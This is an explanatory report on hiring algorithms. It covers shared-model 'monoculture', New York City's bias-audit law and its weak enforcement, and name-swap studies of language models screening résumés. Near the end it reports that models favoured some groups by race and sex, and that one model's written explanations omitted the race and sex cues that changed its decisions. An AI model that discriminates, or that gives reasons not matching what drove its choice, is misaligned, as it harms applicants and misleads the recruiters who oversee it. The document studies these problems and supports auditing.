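### Scoring applicants with 495 models

The researchers also asked whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying more widely. Software can score the same person for hundreds of jobs, an experiment that is impossible with human recruiters. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Changes in the company's systems over the years limited the results to 939 people.

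Everyone in the sample was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11 percent of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that every applicant would receive at least one recommendation, but a sample of 939 cannot establish this for 3.4 million people. Up to about 0.3 percent of all applicants, or some 11,000 people, could receive no recommendations without any of them appearing in a sample of this size.

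Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also estimated which jobs each person might realistically consider. If someone had applied to jobs that used models A and B, the researchers treated B as a realistic option for anyone whom A had assessed. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how often every model drawn rejected that person.

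Systemic rejection first fell below 0.1 percent at 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Because the researchers chose the models at random, this gap cannot come from people continuing to apply after a rejection, but it could still come from differences in ability.

Almost everyone in the data sent fewer than 25 applications, and only 19 people applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. The number needed could be higher than 25, because several positions may use the same model and a recommendation only brings an application to a recruiter's attention. However, most people need far fewer applications to get one recommendation, since 90 percent of those who applied to four positions received at least one.

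Even after 25 applications, the unluckiest applicants risk being rejected every time. The person whom 52 of the 495 models recommended would have about a 6 percent chance of getting no recommendation from 25 models picked at random.

### Whether monoculture leaves more people without jobs

Early theoretical work on monoculture in hiring focused on how it could harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, even if the ranking is wrong. If it used its own evaluator, it would get a fresh judgment of who was best.

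Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee that needs two people. After hiring the first, the committee can take the second name on its list or meet again the next day to make a new ranking. Under fairly general conditions, the new ranking leads to a better second hire on average. They proved that, under similar conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but leads to worse hires overall when both firms adopt it, as they rationally would. They mention applicants being locked out of the market as a separate concern but do not model it.

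*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A result of 1 means failures are no more concentrated than chance would predict. The rough calculation above gives about 3 for four pymetrics applications.

The researchers also tested whether algorithms built from the same components fail the same people. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source. But image-recognition models built from a common base model had less concentrated failures than models trained from scratch. Where failures were concentrated, the effect was usually stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

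The 2022 paper acknowledges that some people must be rejected everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs. This point is central to Hedden and Raghavan's objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They argue that a shared algorithm changes who gets the jobs but not how many jobs exist. Raghavan also helped develop the 2021 model.

Suppose 100 people apply to the same four employers, each with one opening, and each employer's tool recommends 58 of them. If the tools are identical, all four reject the same 42 people, who never reach a recruiter. If the tools decide independently, only about three people are rejected by all four. But in either case, if each employer hires a different person, four of the 100 get jobs.

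Stanford's measure of systemic rejection would be far higher if employers used identical tools, even though employment would be the same. The dispute is partly about whether reaching a recruiter is valuable in itself. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it may give an applicant confidence or interview practice, but think it is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They compare an applicant screened out by an algorithm to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance at the start of the season.

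They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a particular racial group. One biased algorithm can shut out a whole group, but a group can also lose out under many different algorithms, even if none ranks its members last. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find. In the pymetrics study, for example, one company's records were enough to identify 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

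Monoculture is more worrying if the same people remain unemployed year after year. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that long unemployment uses up savings and damages health, and warn that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so different people would rank lowest over time. This reply is weak for pymetrics because its models score game results, which stay fixed for 330 days. Someone who finishes a degree during that time would get the same score from the same model.

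Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the argument that employers learn less under monoculture. If every employer overlooks a good candidate, none of them finds out it was wrong. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate sources of information made better hires overall than firms that shared one source of similar quality. Pooling all the information in one system did better still, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical. Employers would get some of the missing information if they let a random group of rejected applicants through, as Sarah Bana suggests.

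When firms rely on the same scores, they may also leave jobs unfilled that other applicants would have taken. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that share scores and have limited time for interviews. If five firms can each interview one person and all choose the top scorer, they will make at most one hire between them, whereas they could make five if they each interviewed someone different.

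Firms can avoid most of this loss by anticipating where competition will be strongest. In the model, a firm may do best by interviewing applicants in the top and third tenths and skipping the second. When firms can interview only a small share of applicants, choices like these bring total hiring close to the best possible level. But a firm would need hundreds of observations in its own records to work out which applicants its rivals are pursuing. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform would have to tell firms how many others are interviewing each applicant.

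Crowding is probably milder among pymetrics clients than in this model. The tool recommends more than half of all applicants, and most employers have their own models, so their recruiters are unlikely to favour exactly the same applicants.

### Monitoring the market

Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to find out how common monoculture is in hiring and whether it keeps people out of work. The EEOC collects yearly workforce demographics from companies with at least 100 employees, but only as anonymous totals, which cannot show whether several companies rejected the same person. The agency's powers also centre on traits such as race, sex and age, but an algorithm may reject someone everywhere for unrelated reasons.

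Each vendor's market share alone would not show whether employers are rejecting the same applicants. One vendor's models may differ widely from one another, and models from different vendors may reject the same people because they share training data or a base model.

The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which cover the same applicants across many employers. Where privacy rules prevent this, agencies could look for signs of exclusion in the length of job searches, using data such as the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. These data would be much weaker evidence, because job searches also get longer when the economy slows.

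Agencies would have other reasons to track how many employers depend on each vendor. A long outage at a large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers, including federal agencies. Competing employers that pool their data through one vendor might also compete less for workers, and the law already forbids them from agreeing on wages. Bommasani and colleagues ask policymakers to consider how much dependence on one vendor is acceptable but do not propose a limit.

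Records from several vendors on the same people would be especially useful. An agency could check whether two employers with the same vendor agreed about people who applied for similar jobs more often than two with different vendors. Differences in applicants' ability should raise agreement in both cases, so any extra agreement between employers with the same vendor would be much stronger evidence of monoculture than the comparison with fictitious applicants.

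## New York City's mandatory bias audits

pymetrics chose to let outsiders check its tool. Employers in New York City have no such choice. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids them to screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

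The law requires employers that use a covered tool to publish its impact ratios, even if the tool treats every group alike, but it sets no passing score. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 has complied.

### The tools and employers it covers

The law applies to a tool that uses machine learning or a similar technique, produces a simple output such as a score or recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote its rules. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if a computer at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much. A fixed rule that rejects everyone without a degree therefore falls outside the law.

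The rules also define "substantially assist or replace". A tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's reading of the résumé, the law does not cover the tool, even though its score will often decide who gets an interview. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

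The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. It also covers employment agencies in the city. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. An employer can use an unaudited tool to search a bank of résumés or decide whom to invite to apply, according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

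Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool and of what it will assess. An applicant may ask for another selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this as a right to "opt out".

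Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for thirty days could therefore cost up to $44,000, a small sum for a large company.

### What the auditor must calculate

The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor can hire the auditor and share the results with the employers that are its clients, but those employers remain responsible for having a valid audit.

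For a tool that selects or labels applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by each combination of the two. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, as in the four-fifths rule. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations omit because their race or sex is unknown. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The rules do not require a test of statistical significance for each gap.

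For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The employer's cutoff can be very different. If 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the top 100, the auditor still looks at who reached the top 500. Gaps between groups can be much wider near the top of a ranking than in the middle.

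According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 requires no particular action after a bad audit result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The example of a properly conducted audit in the city's rules has such a result. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because three of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The department enforces only the audit and notice requirements and passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

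### The city's example of a merged audit

In the other example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer wants to use a hiring tool to screen résumés and asks the tool's vendor for an audit. The vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The auditor's results for the four largest racial groups are below.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
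|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The Hispanic row is probably a mistake. The example's combined breakdown by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants, 172 of them selected, and those numbers fit the totals for men and women exactly. They give a selection rate of 44 percent and an impact ratio of 0.84, not 0.97.

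The larger problem is that the tables do not separate one employer or job from another. Bommasani and colleagues cite this example in their paper. The city's guidance allows employers to rely on pooled data even if they did not use the tool to fill the same type of position, contrary to the paper's claim that the guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios.

A vendor with the Stanford results could therefore publish pooled ratios of 0.90 or higher for Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, all better than the 0.84 for Black applicants in the city's example. Each client could post those figures, including clients whose jobs were among the 82 that failed for Black applicants.

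An employer can use pooled data even when it has enough of its own, as long as it contributes its records to the pool. Suppose an employer's tool selected 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the employer adds these applicants to the city's example, the pooled ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.84 to 0.81. The employer may publish the 0.81 without disclosing the 0.67.

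New York City's law requires an audit of the "tool", but the rules do not say whether a vendor like pymetrics, which built hundreds of models for its clients, has one tool or hundreds. A stricter reading might count each model as a separate tool, which would prevent an auditor from combining the results of a bank's model with those of a retailer's. One model could still serve several jobs with very different impact ratios.

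### Auditing each position

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. They see this as applying existing US employment standards to algorithms.

Many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable audit. Even in the pymetrics data, the researchers could test fewer than half of the positions for Black applicants, and their minimum of 30 applicants is far too few to detect most gaps. If a tool truly selects 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, an auditor needs about 170 people from each group for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The city's combined race and sex categories divide the applicants further, into 14 groups.

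Requiring a separate audit for every position could backfire under the current rules. When an employer has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, it may use other employers' data or test data, which is any data that does not come from actual use of the tool. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose. Positions with few applicants would therefore give auditors a reason to use this substitute data instead of data from the employer's own applicants.

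A more workable rule would require separate results for each position with enough applicants to test, along with a count of the positions and applicants left out. The summary would not need hundreds of tables. For the Stanford data, one line reporting adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions would be more informative than the pooled ratio. For positions with few applicants, an auditor could combine several years of applications or positions that use the same model. Grouping jobs by occupation is riskier because it hid nearly all the failures in the Stanford study.

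### One published audit

HackerRank (2024), a company that runs online coding tests for employers, posted an audit prompted by the law. The audited tool looks for plagiarism by tracking how an applicant writes and revises code, and it flags those who seem to have had outside help. HackerRank says that it never rejects anyone automatically and that employers can replay the code before deciding. The auditor, BABL AI, took no position on whether the law covers the tool.

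HackerRank did the testing itself in May 2023, on data from November 2022 to February 2023. BABL AI reviewed the company's methods, documents and samples of its data, and gave its opinion in July 2024. The selection rate here is the share of applicants the tool did *not* flag. The last column below, which is not in the audit, gives the share it flagged.

| Group | Applicants | Not flagged | Impact ratio as published | Flagged |
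|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,127 | 86.0% | 1.000 | 14.0% |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 0.971 | 16.5% |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 0.900 | 22.6% |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 0.866 | 23.8% |

The ratio for women was 0.982. The audit also lists three Native American applicants, too few to calculate a ratio, and 1,053 people of unknown race. The ratio of 0.866 for Black applicants appears to be an error, since 76.2 divided by 86.0 is 0.886, though both figures are above 0.8.

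The gap looks much larger when measured by the unfavourable outcome. The tool flagged Black applicants 1.7 times as often as Hispanic applicants, a gap nearly six times what chance would typically produce in groups of this size. Most people in every group were not flagged, so the ratio between the groups' unflagged shares stays close to 1. An impact ratio of 0.87 or 0.89 therefore gives little indication of the gap, though the gap does not prove that the tool is wrong about who cheated.

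HackerRank did not have applicants' own answers about their race and sex, so it used software that infers both from names. The department's guidance says that auditors cannot use inferred data. BABL AI acknowledged that the data would probably count as "test data" and warned readers about its limits, but did not change its opinion.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race tend to hide gaps between groups. Suppose a tool advances 85 percent of white applicants and 65 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. If a fifth of the people labelled white are actually Black, and a fifth of those labelled Black are white, the measured rates become 81 and 69 percent. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a failing tool appears to pass.

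BABL AI gave HackerRank a "PASS" on every part of the audit and overall. This meant that HackerRank met the auditor's own criteria, which mostly concern whether the company tested properly, documented its work and put someone in charge of the risk. A ratio below 0.8 would not have meant automatic failure, but the company would have had to justify it. BABL AI also states in the report that it does not certify the system as "bias-free", which an employer that reads only the word "PASS" could easily miss. The tables do not separate employers or jobs, so they cannot show whether the tool flags some groups more often in particular tests.

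### What 116 audits left out

The HackerRank audit's weaknesses are common. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because there was no central register. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

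Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source in the remaining 9 percent. Some of the test data had no connection to hiring. In at least one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit will show nearly equal rates across groups for any tool, because the tool did not produce the scores.

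In the audits based on real applicants, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. For 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify which jobs the data covered. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue tools probably contained results from the same analyses. The rules allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue could wrongly assume that the results describe JetBlue's hiring.

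Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96 percent of the ratios in the 13 audit reports they collected were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's first example has 23. If every audit had that many, and each ratio had a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8 independently of the others, about 60 percent of audits would include at least one low ratio. Many low ratios may therefore reflect small groups and chance, which is another reason to require significance tests.

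Missing demographic data could change many of the results. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move. For a group with *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants of unknown race, the possible selection rates run

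from s / (a + x) to (s + x) / (a + x).

To calculate the group's lowest possible selection rate, the researchers assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all. For the highest possible rate, they assumed instead that the tool selected them all. They then divided each rate by the selection rate of the most-selected group, which they left unchanged.

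The city's example includes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 170 of 390 to 170 of 640, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If all 250 were Black and selected, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

By this method, 70 percent of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8, but that figure rests on an assumption the researchers consider unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Under that assumption, about 38 of the 250 missing applicants in the city's example would be Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77.

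A tool is unlikely to reject every member of a group who skips a survey question, so even 28 percent probably overstates how many ratios are really that low. But the figure does show that many published ratios cannot establish that the tool meets the four-fifths rule. Auditors could narrow the range of possible ratios by using the number of unknown applicants selected, which employers already have. If the tool in the city's example selected 120 of the 250 unknown applicants, at most 130 rejected Black applicants could be missing from the table, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish selection rates for the unknown group for this reason.

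### Enforcement

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for a problem in enforcing the law. When an employer posts no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no automated hiring tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The researchers found 13 reports and 13 notices, which were few for a city where automated hiring tools are common, but they could not conclude that the other employers were violating the law. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action by the department.

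In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Enforcement was supposed to rely on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (2026). They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits.

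The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had rarely used its own written procedure for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews started from companies that researchers already knew had published audits, so neither could identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

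The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because it lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the department keeps its promises, but applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them are unlikely to complain.

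Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm now advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. After a City Council hearing in October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. This makes the department more likely to look for violations itself, which it had declined to commit to before Levine arrived.

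The City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The required audit calculations, however, appear unchanged. The city's online code lists no amendment to the bias audit rule since it took effect in May 2023, and the rule still includes the example that merges several employers' applicants.

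## Name-swap tests of language models that screen résumés

Many newer hiring tools give the whole résumé, name included, to a language model. Researchers test whether the name affects the result by submitting the same résumé under different names. New York City's required audits cannot show this, because they compare groups of applicants who differ in many ways. The Stanford study cannot show it either, because the pymetrics models scored games and never received a name, and the study's data end in 2022.

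Name-swap tests have produced conflicting results. A 2024 experiment found that models usually preferred white-associated names. Most later experiments found smaller preferences for women and often for Black applicants, and a September 2026 test of recent models found almost no preference. The results differ partly because of how the tests are designed, since a model can appear fair under a simple prompt but show bias when the prompt resembles one an employer would write.

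### What a swapped name isolates

In the simplest name-swap test, a researcher gives a language model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, such as Greg and Jamal, and asks separately whether to interview each applicant. As in experiments on employers, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name, though a name can suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race.

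Only the résumés on which the two decisions differ carry information about a preference. If the model approves only Greg for *b* résumés and only Jamal for *c* résumés, the usual test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and treats a result above 3.84 as too large to put down to chance. Suppose an employer tests 500 résumés and the name changes 25 decisions, 18 in Greg's favour and 7 in Jamal's. The result is 4.0, so the test detects a gap of only 2.2 percentage points. An audit of real outcomes needs about 170 applicants from each group for a good chance of detecting a 15-point gap. Name swaps are therefore practical for jobs that attract too few applicants for an ordinary audit.

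However, the method removes every real difference between applicants, including differences that a model may weigh unfairly. Suppose that, with names hidden, a model would recommend 60 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, and that a Black-associated name raises an applicant group's rate by 3 percentage points. A name-swap test would find a small bias in favour of Black applicants. In actual hiring, the model would recommend 47 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78.

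### The University of Washington experiment

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, all derived from the open model Mistral 7B. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. A screening tool can use it to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, though the model does not write an assessment.

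The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They added first names typical of Black or white men or women to the résumés, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They tested nearly 40,000 pairings of a résumé and a job with each of 80 first names, making more than three million comparisons. They then selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to each job description and checked whether any group appeared significantly more often than another.

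White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst and never had the advantage in direct comparisons with white men.

The university's announcement, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), reported that the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". That figure is the share of tests in which white-associated names had a significant advantage, not the chance that a white applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant. In their later summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan explain that they ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, so 85% is about 23 tests.

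The 85 percent figure also does not measure the size of the advantage, since even a small gap is statistically significant in a large enough sample. If every test produced a shortlist of 10,000 résumés split 51 to 49 in favor of white names, journalists could report that the models preferred white names 100 percent of the time.

The results also depended on which names the researchers chose. To reflect the US population, they used white-associated names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black-associated ones. Matching names by frequency in a different way could change which race the models favoured in most tests, so the models may have been reacting partly to how common a name was. The experiment is good evidence that these three related models respond to names, but weak evidence about chatbots that read and grade résumés.

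### Real applications for teaching jobs

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models that grade job applications. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers.

An earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), describes the design. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed other clues, such as a mention of a husband. The model received a job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It wrote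 a summary and then rated the candidate from 1 to 5. When the researchers asked the models to state a candidate's race and sex, usually more than 90 percent of the answers matched the intended ones.

Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women scored slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored slightly higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues report in the *Supplemental Material* that these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, mostly at the strictest cut-offs. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidance, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

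The study also compared the ratings of the real applicants, whose qualifications differed. If the district had hired only candidates whom GPT-3.5 rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have done better than white applicants, but white applicants would have done better if it had also accepted those rated 4. These estimates are imprecise, but almost all of the 11 models would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. An employer that ran only the name-swap test would have found the small preference for minority names but missed the larger gaps among its applicants.

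The impact ratios changed little when the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, so hiding names would not have solved the problem. Software could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained, such as their past jobs and the way they spoke.

### Which groups the models favour

Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men and Black men 0.30 points less. If employers advanced only candidates who scored at least 80, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4. Combining Black men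 and women in an audit would hide most of these differences, because they nearly cancel out.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to give fictitious candidates a phone interview for real entry-level jobs. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name. The table shows six of the models.

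| Model | Released | Candidates approved in the race test | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White, by 2.1 points | Men, by 1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | No significant gap | Women, by 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black, by 3.0 points | Women, by 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black, by 1.0 point | Women, by 2.1 points |
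| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black, by 1.6 points | Women, by 0.7 points |

Only GPT-3.5 favoured white names, by about as much as the real employers in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment did. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no significant racial gap.

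Almost all these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Even with Llama, which selected Black names more often, the impact ratio for white candidates was about 0.93. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail. It approved roughly 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, a ratio of 0.79 for men. A gap of about six percentage points produces a ratio this low because Haiku approved so few people overall.

A model can also make erratic decisions while showing only a small average gap. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b approved only 13 percent of candidates in the race test, and in nearly 12 percent of pairs it approved one candidate and rejected the other. More than two in five of its approvals went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. These reversals were split almost evenly by race, so the approval rates differed by only 0.16 percentage points. Names may not have caused all of the reversals,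 since models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and an auditor could check for this by submitting the same résumé twice.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. But they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from it. In Gao's experiment it favoured men and white candidates. In the teaching experiment it favoured women and minorities, and in An's it favoured women but penalised Black men. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different tasks. One experiment asked for a yes or no, another for a score out of 100, and the third for a written summary and ratings based partly on interviews. It is therefore risky to infer from one experiment which group a model will favour in a different hiring process.

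Gao's and Gaebler's teams both suspect that the preference for women and minorities comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to remove bias. This is plausible, but neither team compared the same model before and after post-training. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* warns against treating the preference as a "fairness fix", because it may be an overcorrection.

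Comparing two names also does not show whether the model raised one group's scores or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name. For one poorly matched job, a fast version of Gemini scored résumés from Black, Hispanic and white candidates lower than the résumé with no name, while some other models scored named candidates higher.

*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. Research on India is more limited, and its findings also conflict, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped names associated with caste, region and gender in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

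### Adding a company description

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a fair result can depend on the prompt. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the tested models. Karvonen and Marks began with a simple screening prompt, real résumés from information technology workers, and instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no racial or gender bias.

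The researchers then kept the anti-bias instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included a description of Meta, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

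Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent brought it back. Deleting the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds left the gaps about the same size, which suggests those phrases were not the main cause.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who read an explanation would find only ordinary reasons, such as the candidate's experience, and would have to see both versions of the résumé to notice the problem.

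Removing names did not prevent bias either. The researchers removed the names from some résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal more than race, but a method designed to remove the model's information about race also reduced this gap, which suggests that race played a part.

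The method changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers gave open models texts about Black and white people and averaged these numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race. For each new résumé, they replaced the model's internal state, *v*, with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where *v·u* measures the state's position along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average 4 on this scale and texts about Black people average 2, the formula puts every applicant at 3. The researchers did the same for sex.

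This change usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot make the change because it cannot access the model's internal numbers, but the company that runs the model could.

Even the more realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, which most employers would include, so the experiment does not measure the bias in any actual hiring tool. It does show that ordinary details can make a fair result unfair.

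### Recent models and recognisable tests

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format of the question changes the result for five newer models: the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and the commercial models GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google). In an earlier experiment on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side.

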